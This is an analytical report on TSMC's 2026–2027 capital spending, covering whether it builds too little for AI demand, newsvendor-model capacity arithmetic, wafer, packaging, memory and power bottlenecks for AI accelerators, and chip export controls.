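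Part of the promised revenue comes from AI developers that don't yet make a profit. In January 2026, Microsoft reported about $625 billion in signed contracts for future services, of which about 45%, roughly $280 billion, came from OpenAI. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $20 billion a year, and it was spending more than it earned. It could honor contracts of that size only if its revenue kept growing very quickly or its investors kept funding it. Much of the cloud companies' promised revenue therefore depends on the same investors who became nervous in the autumn.

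More efficient AI models could also reduce the need for chips. But Wei told analysts in October that wider use of open-source models would increase demand for advanced chips by making AI more efficient and easier to adopt, according to 张. He is right only if use grows faster than efficiency. If a new model needs half as much computing per task, total demand rises only if people give it more than twice as many tasks. AI agents make this more likely. Even if each call takes half as much computing as before, an agent that calls a model 50 times to finish one job needs 25 times as much as a single answer used to.

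The present shortage shows that buyers want more computing power than they can get at current prices, but not that they will earn enough from it to justify the next round of purchases. The assumption that they will is the least certain of the four premises, and TSMC has no special knowledge of it. If it is wrong, the cloud companies will eventually cut their orders, however rich they are.

### The unchanged budget in October

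In October, TSMC raised its 2026 revenue forecast but left its capital budget unchanged. The higher forecast is not further proof that demand will last, nor does the unchanged budget imply that TSMC doubts it will.

TSMC's higher revenue forecast shows that customers are buying in 2026, because the extra revenue will come from fabs that are already running. The capital budget is mainly for capacity that will be useful from 2028, but TSMC could hardly have spent much more so late in the year, even if it had become more optimistic. Unlike in October 2022, TSMC did not cut the budget, which suggests that its view of demand had not become much worse by 15 October.

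Wei was talking about consumer products and other price-sensitive markets when he said that TSMC had been "prudent in our business planning going into 2027," as Chan quotes him. He had said nearly the same in January and July, but some coverage presented the remark as caution about the year as a whole. Radar Digital's *TSMC has record profit of NT$ 763 billion in the 3rd quarter* (2026) puts the caution in its headline but explains that it isn't a forecast of falling AI demand.

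TSMC said in October that it was too early to give a capital budget for 2027. 张 reports that analysts surveyed by Bloomberg expect $75 billion on average, while Goldman Sachs forecasts $85 billion and UBS $90 billion. A budget of $75 billion would be 21% more than the midpoint for 2026.

Even a budget of that size wouldn't prove that demand was still growing, because some of the money will pay for tools TSMC ordered in 2026. The cloud companies' next results, due around the end of January, may be more informative. They will be the first since share prices fell in November, and will show whether the companies have kept their spending plans for 2027.

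## Whether TSMC is building too little

In January 2026, Ben Thompson accused TSMC of spending too little, at a time when many investors feared that companies were spending too much on AI. In *TSMC Risk*, published in his technology business newsletter Stratechery, he argued that TSMC's caution after 2022 had caused the chip shortage and that its customers were bearing the consequences.

### Thompson's argument

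TSMC's capex fell in both 2023 and 2024, even though the large cloud companies began to spend far more on data centers soon after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Since a fab takes years to build, low spending in those years meant too few wafers in 2026. Thompson calls TSMC a "brake" on the AI boom. As evidence that the shortage was already costing money, he quotes executives of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, who had all told investors that they could use or sell more computing power than they had.

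Thompson considers TSMC's caution rational. Most of a foundry's costs are fixed, so if demand falls short, TSMC still bears the depreciation and may face years of weak prices. Wei said in January that careless spending would be "a big disaster to TSMC for sure." If TSMC builds too few fabs, however, most of the lost income would have gone to the cloud companies. Thompson concludes that TSMC has passed its risk on to them. They may not notice the risk, because a company doesn't go bankrupt from a lack of chips.

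He thinks asking TSMC to build more is useless because it has already declined that risk. In his view, only a rival that could take its business would change its mind, so the cloud companies and chip designers should help Samsung or Intel become one.

Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs raised a similar concern on TSMC's January call. He said AI use was growing much faster than TSMC's AI revenue, so the gap between supply and demand remained. Wei replied that each new generation of Nvidia chips doubles or triples performance, and he is right that this lets AI use grow faster than the number of wafers. But he agreed with Lu that there was a shortage, and said TSMC's wafer supply was still the bottleneck.

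### The newsvendor model

Economists have a standard way to analyze such a decision, named after a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Let *C*u be the loss from each unit of demand the seller can't meet, and *C*o the loss from each unit left over. One more unit saves *C*u if demand turns out to be higher than supply, and costs *C*o if it doesn't. The seller should therefore keep adding units until the probability of covering all demand reaches

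*C*u / (*C*u + *C*o).

If a shortage costs TSMC as much as a surplus of the same size, the best capacity covers demand half the time. If the shortage costs three times as much, the best capacity covers demand 75% of the time.

#### TSMC's side

All the numbers in this example are assumptions. A wafer sells for $20,000 and costs $3,000 in materials, labor and electricity. Depreciation on the capacity to make it adds another $4,000, which TSMC bears even if the capacity stays idle. The profit is $13,000, or 65% of the price, close to TSMC's actual gross margin.

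If TSMC loses every order it can't fill, *C*u is $13,000 and *C*o is $4,000. TSMC should then build enough capacity to have a 76% chance of meeting all demand (13 ÷ 17). That is not cautious at all, because with margins this high, TSMC also loses a lot when it runs short.

Thompson's argument therefore depends on what customers do when TSMC turns them away. If they have nowhere else to go, most will wait and buy later. If TSMC permanently loses only a fifth of the orders it can't fill, *C*u drops to $2,600 and the best probability to 39%. If a good rival exists, and each customer TSMC turns away takes both that order and a second one to the rival, *C*u rises to $26,000 and the probability to 87%. This is why Thompson thinks competition would do more than pleading to get TSMC to build more.

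#### The cloud company's side

A cloud company gets 25 working accelerators from the same wafer and would earn $5,000 on each over the accelerator's life, after all costs, so a missing wafer costs it $125,000. Even if the company had to pay the $4,000 for idle capacity itself, it would want TSMC to build enough to have a 97% chance of meeting demand.

That is probably too high, because the cloud company's customers may wait too. They can't easily switch to another cloud company when all of them are short of chips. If the company permanently loses only a fifth of the sales it can't make right away, its loss is $25,000 per wafer and the probability is 86%.

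The table converts the probabilities into capacity, assuming demand in 2029 is equally likely to be anywhere from 100,000 to 200,000 wafers a month.

| Whose losses count | Loss per missing wafer | Loss per idle wafer | Best probability of covering demand | Best capacity, wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, most customers wait | $2,600 | $4,000 | 39% | 139,000 |
| TSMC, unfilled orders lost | $13,000 | $4,000 | 76% | 176,000 |
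| TSMC, strong rival | $26,000 | $4,000 | 87% | 187,000 |
| Cloud company, most customers wait | $25,000 | $4,000 | 86% | 186,000 |
| Cloud company, unmet sales lost | $125,000 | $4,000 | 97% | 197,000 |

In practice, a cloud company pays nothing for TSMC's idle fabs, so it has no reason to stop asking for more capacity. It can also wait to order many of its chips until it knows more about demand, but TSMC has to start building years earlier.

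The model leaves out some of TSMC's risks. Excess capacity could force TSMC to cut prices on all its wafers, including those it would have sold anyway. A 5% price cut would cost it almost $9 billion a year at its 2026 revenue. But TSMC can reduce the cost of a mistake by putting up a building first and ordering the tools when demand is clearer.

### How much TSMC held back after 2022

The fall in capex that Thompson criticizes was modest in dollars. If TSMC had kept spending at its 2022 rate of $36.3 billion a year, it would have spent $12.4 billion more over 2023 and 2024, about half the price of the fab it is considering in Texas. To relieve the present shortage noticeably, TSMC would have had to increase its spending. Growth of 20% a year from 2022 would have added almost $36 billion over the two years, enough for one and a half such fabs.

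In early 2023, during the slump in phone and PC chips, an increase in capital spending would have been hard to justify. The first shortage of AI chips was also due to a lack of packaging capacity. In September 2023, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said the company had enough AI chips but could meet only about 80% of demand for CoWoS, its advanced packaging technology.

The criticism is more convincing by 2024. Nvidia's data center sales had more than tripled in a year, yet TSMC spent slightly less than in 2023. If TSMC had begun more fabs then, they could have started production in 2026 or 2027, when it is short of wafers.

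TSMC's capacity has grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, which seems to support Thompson too, but this average is a poor measure of how quickly TSMC is adding capacity for AI. It covers all nodes, including the oldest, where TSMC has been cutting capacity. If advanced nodes made up 35% of its wafers and received all of a 7% increase, their capacity would grow by 20%. TSMC plans to put most of its new capacity into advanced nodes, 박 reports, and the N2 family is growing much faster than the average. Growth of 20% would still be too little for a market growing by half every year.

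TSMC also expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. On 23 November, after weeks of falling share prices, Hou told a meeting with Taiwan's premier that short-term swings had not changed the industry's growth, according to DIGITIMES. In its headline, DIGITIMES reported that advanced capacity was still short of demand.

A shortage doesn't prove that TSMC was too cautious in its planning. A company that builds enough to cover demand 86% of the time will still run short in about one case out of seven. Whether TSMC was too cautious depends on whether it could have known how fast demand would grow, and outside forecasts suggest that few people knew.

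### Forecasts of TSMC's capex in 2027

Analysts have raised their estimates of TSMC's 2027 capex all year. The January figures come from iTiger's *Goldman Sachs Raises Taiwan Semiconductor (TSM.US) Profit Forecast* (2026) and TrendForce, the spring figures from Investing.com's *Bank of America Raises TSMC Capex Forecast on Chip Demand*, and the August figures from 謝 (2026), *台積電 2027 年資本支出可能上看 850 億美元，美銀維持買進、目標價 3,100 元*. Citi's October estimate comes from 金融界's *花旗预计台积电到2027年营收增幅或保持四成以上，明年AI相关营收增长或接近翻倍* (2026), the other October figures from 张, and the November figures from 钛媒体's *美银：预计台积电2027年资本开支或达900亿美元，先进制程扩产加速*.

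| Date in 2026 | Individual forecasts for 2027, US$ billion | Average of analysts, US$ billion |
|---|---|---|
| January | Goldman Sachs 54; Fubon and Morgan Stanley above 55 | |
| Spring | Bank of America 75, up from 63 | 65 |
| August | Bank of America 78 | 75 |
| October | Citi 81; Goldman Sachs 85; UBS 90 | 75 |
| November | Bank of America 83 | About 80 |

The averages come from different surveys, so small changes between them mean little, but the overall rise is large. Goldman Sachs raised its forecast by 57% between January and October. In January, its analyst already predicted that demand would exceed supply, but he expected TSMC to spend only $54 billion in 2027, less than it will spend in 2026. Outsiders who wanted TSMC to invest more also underestimated how much it would need to invest.

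Bank of America now thinks capital spending of $80–90 billion is possible, because TSMC's board approved more than twice as much spending in 2026 as in 2025. A smaller share is going to buildings and cleanrooms, which 謝 reports made up 35% of the approvals in the twelve months to August, compared with an average of 47% in 2024 and 2025. TSMC seems to be shifting from building fabs to equipping them, which is what its customers need most.

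These forecasts partly answer Thompson's argument. When he wrote, TSMC planned to raise its capex by 32% in 2026. It now plans an increase of 52%, much closer to the 59% that the four largest cloud companies planned at the start of the year. The two rates don't have to match, because cloud companies' budgets also include power equipment, buildings and memory chips. Memory chips have become much more expensive, and a cloud company that pays more for the same memory doesn't need more wafers from TSMC.

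According to Ray Data Co's *TSMC Earnings, New N3 Fabs, The Nvidia Ramp* (2026), by April Thompson thought TSMC's tone had gone from skeptical to convinced, partly because Wei spoke in unusual detail about AI agents.

Still, Citi expects revenue to grow by more than 40% in 2027. At that rate, capex of $81 billion would be about 33% of revenue, slightly less than in 2026, so TSMC wouldn't be taking a bigger risk relative to its size. It would be keeping up with its market, whereas a company worried about losing customers might build far ahead of it.

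### TSMC's replies

TSMC denies that it is holding back. According to 张, Wei said in October that the company did not intend to leave business to others and wanted to seize every opportunity it could. This is believable for 2026 and 2027, because tools and construction workers are scarce and a new fab could add few wafers before 2028.

A shortage of tools keeps TSMC from catching up quickly, but TSMC's earlier caution helped cause that shortage. If TSMC had ordered more in 2024, ASML and its suppliers would have had a reason to expand sooner, so TSMC is partly responsible for falling behind.

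The company's other reply is that it has to stay profitable in bad years as well as good ones. In January, Huang said that TSMC plans for a healthy use of its capacity "through the cycle." He aimed for a return on equity (yearly profit as a share of shareholders' capital) in the high-20% range. He also said higher prices in recent years had only just covered the rising cost of tools, materials and labor.

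TSMC can take more risk under these targets. Its return on equity was 45.5% in the third quarter, 张 reports, far above the target. Its gross margin could also absorb a year of overspending. Several such years would be dangerous, but nobody is asking TSMC to spend without regard to demand for that long.

TSMC's shareholders may object sooner. Its shares fell in July after it raised its budget, as investors worried about the cost and future margins, according to Webull's *Analyst Calls Taiwan Semiconductor 'Very Solid' Despite Post-Earnings Pullback*. TSMC's customers want it to build more, but its shareholders would bear the loss if fabs sat idle.

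### Samsung and Intel as alternatives

If Thompson is right about competition, TSMC should invest more as its rivals become more credible. So far they have taken little business from it. The largest public example is Tesla's July 2025 contract with Samsung, worth $16.5 billion and running through 2033. That is about $2 billion a year, or roughly 1% of TSMC's expected 2026 revenue. Mujtaba reports in *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs* that Tesla is using both Samsung and TSMC for its next AI chips.

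Mujtaba writes that Samsung has attracted more foundry customers but still focuses mainly on memory. The AI boom has made memory very profitable, which gives Samsung less reason to put its money and cleanrooms into competing with TSMC.

Intel was badly prepared for the shortage. Stratechery's *The Chip Fly in the AI Ointment* summarizes Thompson's January view that Intel was missing a huge opportunity because it had sold off capacity. By April, Intel had joined Terafab and was rumored to be on track to win large customers for 14A, its upcoming manufacturing process, by the end of the year, though finished chips for those customers would still be years away.

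TSMC's market share reached a record in the second quarter of 2026, so there is no sign yet of customers leaving in large numbers. Departures could take years to reduce that share, because a customer that chose Intel in 2026 might not receive many chips before 2029. TSMC doesn't act worried, though. Supply chain sources say that in October it was increasingly open about its bargaining power (Chen 2026, *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*).

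All this counts against Thompson's claim that only competition would persuade TSMC to take more risk. Stronger evidence of demand apparently persuaded TSMC to raise its 2026 budget by $8 billion within six months, while its market share was growing. Competition may matter more in the next few years, especially if Terafab gives large customers a way to make their own chips.

### Prepayments and long contracts

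The newsvendor example also suggests that the cloud companies could get more capacity without a new rival to TSMC by paying TSMC to build more. If TSMC built for 186,000 wafers a month instead of 139,000, it would lose about $72 million a month on average, because more of its tools would be idle. The cloud companies would gain about $440 million, so they could cover TSMC's loss and still be much better off.

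One way to do this is a take-or-pay contract, in which the customer reserves capacity and pays a fee for any part it doesn't use. If customers covered $3,000 of the $4,000 that an idle wafer costs TSMC, *C*o would fall to $1,000. TSMC's best capacity would then rise to 172,000 wafers, which would have a 72% chance of covering demand, up from 39%.

A price increase would raise the best capacity much less. Morgan Stanley expects TSMC to raise leading-edge wafer prices by 5 to 10% in 2027, while Goldman Sachs expects a low-to-mid single-digit increase, according to TrendForce. In the example, a 10% increase raises the best capacity only from 139,000 to 143,000 wafers.

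Chip companies have used such contracts before. During the shortage of 2021, TSMC accepted several billion dollars in advance from customers who wanted to reserve capacity. Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2023 lists about $3.4 billion of advance payments to suppliers. It also lists charges of about $2.2 billion after demand fell, partly for chips Nvidia had already received and partly for supplies it had promised to buy and no longer needed. Without those promises, Nvidia's suppliers would have borne more of the loss.

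GlobalFoundries, an American foundry that makes older kinds of chips, relied on long contracts even more. When it went public in 2021, it had agreements worth about $20 billion, with about $2.5 billion in advance payments and reservation fees. When demand weakened in 2023, some customers paid for capacity they didn't use, and others renegotiated. The contracts softened the downturn but didn't guarantee full fabs.

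TSMC has enough cash to build fabs without its customers' money, so an advance payment alone would make little difference to it now. It needs someone else to bear the loss if a fab is idle. A customer's binding promise to pay for unused capacity does that, even with no money upfront. A deposit doesn't if TSMC has to return it when the customer orders less.

The contract would also have to cover the years when the new tools are running. A promise to buy wafers in 2027 does little to reduce the risk of a fab that opens in 2029. Nvidia or Google would have to commit to buying chips into the 2030s, before its engineers have designed them. Reserving general N2 or A14 capacity is therefore more practical than ordering a particular product.

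TSMC has its own reasons to be wary of letting customers reserve capacity. Wei says the company doesn't play favorites among its customers. Avoiding favoritism would be harder if the richest ones had reserved most of the capacity. Fixed reservations would also make it harder to shift wafers between accelerators and CPUs when either runs short. A neocloud would also be least likely to keep its promise in a downturn, when TSMC would need the money.

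The most useful guarantees would come from the large cloud companies, which are best able to pay and, according to Thompson, have the most to lose from a shortage. In January, TSMC said these companies were contacting it directly to ask for capacity. If Microsoft, for example, is sure it will need the chips in 2030, it can promise to pay for the capacity even if it doesn't end up needing it. TSMC has good reason to doubt Microsoft's forecast if Microsoft refuses to make that promise.

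## How new capacity becomes AI computing power

If TSMC used 10,000 advanced wafers a month for AI, it could make enough dies for roughly 200,000 two-die accelerators a month. Those wafers would be about 3% of the world's N3 and N5 output in 2025. But turning the dies into accelerators would take more than a quarter of that year's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory.

### From wafers to accelerators

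A 300 mm wafer has room for about 64 whole dies of 800 mm². Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip production from company accounts and analysts' reports, excludes a 3 mm rim around the wafer's edge, which would lower the number to about 62.

Yield affects the number of usable dies much more than losses at the wafer's rim do. Epoch AI estimates that 50 to 85% of dies on advanced nodes work, with larger dies toward the bottom of that range. Packaging then ruins a few more. The table starts from 64 dies per wafer and assumes that 95% of packages work.

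| Die yield | Good dies per wafer | Working two-die accelerators per wafer | Accelerators a month from 10,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32 | 15 | 152,000 |
| 70% | 45 | 21 | 213,000 |
| 85% | 54 | 26 | 258,000 |

Nvidia's 2024 sales are a good test of this arithmetic because most of its accelerators that year had a single die of about 800 mm². Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 3.8 million accelerators, containing about 4.0 million such dies. At a yield of 70%, those dies would have taken 95,000 wafers. Epoch AI's supply model implies about 135,000 wafers, or 5.4% of its worldwide estimate of 2.5 million N3 and N5 wafers.

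Part of the gap arises because the model also counts wafers that TSMC finished in 2024 for chips Nvidia sold in 2025, and wafers for some H20 chips that Nvidia couldn't sell after the United States restricted their export to China. Lower yields could explain the rest. The simple calculation may therefore overstate output by up to about 40%.

TSMC's figures suggest that Epoch AI's wafer estimates could be too low. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used $7.0 billion of logic wafers and $8.3 billion of CoWoS packaging in 2025, or $15.3 billion in total. TSMC's "high-teens" share of revenue from accelerators comes to $21–23 billion. TSMC also counts other customers and the controller chips in memory stacks, so the totals needn't match. But if the whole difference were N3 and N5 wafers, accelerators would have made up 20 to 23% of TSMC's revenue from those nodes, compared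 with 11% on Epoch AI's figures.

To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs with the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. A two-die Blackwell GPU is worth roughly 2.5 of them. At a yield of 70%, 10,000 wafers a month would give 2.6 million such GPUs a year, or 6.4 million H100 equivalents. If the 2024 gap is real and not just timing, the figure falls to 4.5 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put all AI computing capacity sold by about the end of 2025 at just over 15 million H100 equivalents. A small share of TSMC's advanced wafers can therefore add a lot of computing power, if everything else is available.

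Epoch AI assumes that a finished wafer becomes a sold accelerator in about ten weeks, with a range of eight to fourteen, and packaging takes up most of that time. The first new N3 fab in Tainan is due to start volume production in the first half of 2027, but it will probably add little computing power before the end of that year because its output will still be small. Chips from the second Arizona fab should reach data centers from about early 2028.

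### How fast computing power is growing

Juniewicz and You (2026) estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, it doubles about every nine months (12 × ln 2 / ln 2.5 ≈ 9.1). It grew faster in 2023, about sixfold, when Nvidia's H100 met the demand that followed ChatGPT.

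This estimate covers new capacity, not the total in use. But if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will soon grow at nearly the same rate, because recent chips will make up most of it. Epoch AI estimates that the total grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

Chip designers rarely publish how many accelerators they sell, so Epoch AI mostly estimates the number by dividing their revenue by estimated prices, using assumptions about the mix of products. It then multiplies the number of chips by each chip's peak speed to estimate total computing power. The errors can be large. For the first quarter of 2024, its central estimate for Nvidia's H100 and H200 is 551,000 chips, with a 90% range of 467,000 to 647,000. For Google's TPU v5e in the last quarter of that year, the range is 184,000 to 443,000. Epoch AI labels some of its Amazon estimates "more speculative."

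Growth rates are more reliable than the totals, since the same percentage error every year cancels out. If Epoch AI always counted 20% too many chips, growth would still be 2.5-fold. But a price assumption that was right for one chip generation and wrong for the next would distort the trend.

Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI found that the slowdown wasn't statistically significant. It may only reflect a lull between chip generations, as Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026. If so, growth should pick up as Rubin sales begin.

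#### Capacity for AI agents

Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, a rate that doubles it every five and a half months, according to *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026). The 2.6-fold estimate covers the same chips but rates them by peak speed, which is how fast a chip can calculate when it has all the data it needs. Li's index, introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

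Memory matters because a model generates text piece by piece, and the chip has to read much of the model from memory for each piece. The chip can save work by reading the model once for many agents, but it then has to store each agent's working context. If a chip holds 60 GB of a model and each agent needs another 2 GB, an H100 with 80 GB of memory has room for 10 agents. Nvidia's B300, with 288 GB, has room for 114, although its peak speed is only about 2.5 times the H100's. Real systems split large models across many chips, so fast links between them matter too, and other limits keep the gain smaller than in this example.

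Errors in the sales data affect both figures, but the 4.6-fold increase is less certain than the 2.6-fold one because it also depends on how well the index represents agents' work. The 4.6-fold increase covers a single year in which buyers moved to a new generation of chips with much more memory, and Li expects growth to slow.

Even this growth may not meet demand. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Epoch AI found that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models process, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

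### More wafers or better chips

Computing power grows much faster than TSMC's total wafer output, which rose 16% in 2025. Better chips account for a fairly small part of the difference. Growth in computing power is the product of three factors, and Epoch AI's figures for 2024 and 2025 allow a rough estimate of each.

| Factor | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3 and N5 wafers worldwide | 2.5 million | 3.8 million | × 1.5 |
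| Share used by the four AI chip designers | 7.1% | About 10% | × 1.4 |
| Computing power per AI wafer | | | × 1.2 |
| **Computing power of AI chips sold** | | | **× 2.5** |

The first two factors together raised the number of wafers used for AI about 2.2-fold, from roughly 177,000 to 383,000. The third factor is the remaining increase needed to reach 2.5. It fits what is known about the chips, because a Blackwell GPU has 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100 but uses two large dies instead of one, so it is only about 1.25 times as fast per die.

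Chips probably improved somewhat more than the table suggests. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, so it had not yet sold some of the silicon from 2025. Peak 8-bit speed also leaves out the memory gains that Li's index includes. Better chips mattered much more for running agents.

Somala and You (2026) report in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose about 65% from the second to the third quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while the chips' combined computing power doubled. The average TPU shipped was therefore about 21% more powerful than in the previous quarter (2 ÷ 1.65 ≈ 1.21).

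AI could take a growing share of advanced wafers because its share started small. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably used more N3 wafers in 2025 than the four AI chip designers combined. If AI wafers keep growing 2.2-fold a year and total advanced output grows by 20% a year, AI's share would rise from 10% in 2025 to 62% in 2028 and hit the 100% limit in 2029. If total output grows by 50% a year, the share would reach only 32% in 2028. TSMC's new fabs therefore matter more toward the end of the decade, when there will be fewer phone and PC wafers left for AI to displace.

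A die of the same size holds more circuitry on the newer N3 node than on N5. Nvidia is moving to N3 with Rubin, so computing power per wafer should rise faster in 2026 and 2027 than it did in 2025. But Rubin will compete for N3 wafers, which are already scarce, while Blackwell could use N5.

### Which input limits production

The next table shows what one year of accelerators from 10,000 wafers a month would need, compared with world supply in 2025. It assumes a die yield of 70%, 16 packages per CoWoS wafer, and 288 GB of memory per accelerator at $13 per GB.

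| Input | Needed for one year | World supply in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3 and N5 wafers | 120,000 | 3.8 million | 3% |
| CoWoS wafers | 168,000 | About 640,000 | 26% |
| High-bandwidth memory | $10 billion | $35 billion | 29% |

The proportions match Nvidia's consumption in 2025, when Epoch AI estimates it used 7.4% of the logic wafers, 58.5% of CoWoS capacity and 69.3% of the memory. A chip designer can outbid a phone company for more N5 wafers, but not for CoWoS or high-bandwidth memory, because nearly all the other buyers of those make AI chips too.

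However, AI's share of capacity doesn't by itself show whether that capacity is short. AI would account for nearly all CoWoS use even if a third of the lines were idle, because little else needs CoWoS. AI used only a tenth of advanced wafers in 2025, yet Wei told analysts in January 2026 that wafers were the bottleneck.

#### Packaging and memory

In late 2024 and early 2025, packaging was the main limit. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98 to 99% of CoWoS capacity. TSMC then expanded that capacity so quickly that the designers' share fell to about 84% by the end of 2025, even though they were buying more.

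Memory supply tightened at the same time, and the four designers took 97% of it in the last quarter of 2025. Each new chip needs more memory than the last. Nvidia's B200 has 192 GB and its B300 has 288 GB, so when Nvidia moves to the B300, memory makers have to supply 50% more for the same number of accelerators. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI expects the memory bottleneck to last through 2027. It says all three suppliers have effectively sold out, and that customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines.

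Wei gave a different account in July 2026, when he said packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. Epoch AI's consumption data stop at the end of 2025, so packaging may have tightened again since then. Wei also knows TSMC's packaging lines far better than outsiders do, but he sees less of the memory makers' business. Packaging and memory are probably both short in 2026, and which one holds up a chip designer may depend on whether it reserved its memory early.

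TechInsights' *AI Supercomputers and the HBM4 Rollout* also stresses packaging, but its meaning of the term also includes the work of memory makers, who build high-bandwidth memory by stacking very thin dies and connecting them vertically. If that step limits output, more CoWoS lines at TSMC wouldn't solve the problem, which Epoch AI would record as a memory shortage and TechInsights as a packaging problem.

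#### Wafers

Epoch AI considers logic wafers a "softer constraint" for 2024 and 2025 but expects them to become a more serious one over the next few years, as AI chips move to N3. TSMC has also warned that supply will be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, so wafers are the input most likely to join memory as the main limit in 2027. The new N3 fabs in Tainan, Arizona and Kumamoto should bring some relief in 2028, though by then AI's share of advanced wafers could be three to six times its 2025 level.

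#### Electricity

The 2.6 million accelerators in the example need about 5 gigawatts, at 2 kilowatts each including servers and cooling. All the chips in Epoch AI's sales data would have drawn just over 10 gigawatts at the start of 2026, not counting servers and cooling. By July, AI computing was using tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

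Buyers disagree about whether power or chip supply is the bigger problem. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a podcast interview in autumn 2025 that power was, and that the company could end up with chips it had nowhere to plug in. But Wei said in January that the cloud companies he had asked were more worried about chips, and TSMC's inspectors reported in October that American sites were well prepared.

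Both accounts can be right, because power is a local limit. A company can send a GPU to whichever site is ready, but it can't easily move a grid connection. A power shortage at some sites therefore delays data centers there without reducing the number of chips the world can use, as long as other sites have room. Chips are more likely than power to be the overall limit in 2026 and 2027. The limit in 2028 is much less clear, because each year's chips need more new power than the last year's, and a power plant or a large grid connection can take as long to build as a fab.

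### AI forecasts and controls on chip supply

Forecasts of AI progress often assume that the computing power used to train models will keep growing rapidly. For the most notable models, it has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, mainly through larger AI supercomputers, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The world's supply of AI computing power is now growing more slowly than that.

The leading developers have kept up their pace by taking a larger share of the supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's AI computing power. If their computing power grew fourfold a year and the world's grew 2.5-fold, they would have all of it in about three and a half years. Because other companies need chips too, they would have to slow down well before that unless the whole industry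 built faster.

TSMC's record budget doesn't change this calculation much before 2028, when most of the new capacity begins production. Any forecast that computing power will grow more than 2.5-fold in 2027 must assume better chips, more wafers from existing fabs, or a shift of capacity from phones and PCs to AI. AI progress can still speed up without more chips if developers find more efficient methods, so a limit on chip supply doesn't limit AI progress to the same degree.

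The small number of suppliers also makes chips a useful means for governments to control AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry and colleagues, makes this argument and notes that AI chips are easier to detect, count and withhold than data or algorithms. The United States already restricts exports of AI chips, chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory to China. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10%, including Chinese-made chips, in China. Export controls are one reason for the gap, but American companies would have been the largest buyers without them.

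The memory controls show how timing can weaken such a policy. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before the rules took effect. Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator uses four stacks, so this was enough for 1.75 million accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei was selling about 100,000 a quarter in 2024, and at that rate the stockpile would have lasted more than four years. Huawei has reason to produce faster and use more memory per chip, which would use up the stockpile sooner, but the controls still couldn't stop its production right away.

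How quickly a restriction takes effect depends on where in the supply chain a government applies it. A ban on selling finished accelerators affects new data centers within months, unless buyers have stockpiled them. Fabs keep running the EUV machines they already have, so a ban on selling new ones takes years to reduce the supply of chips.
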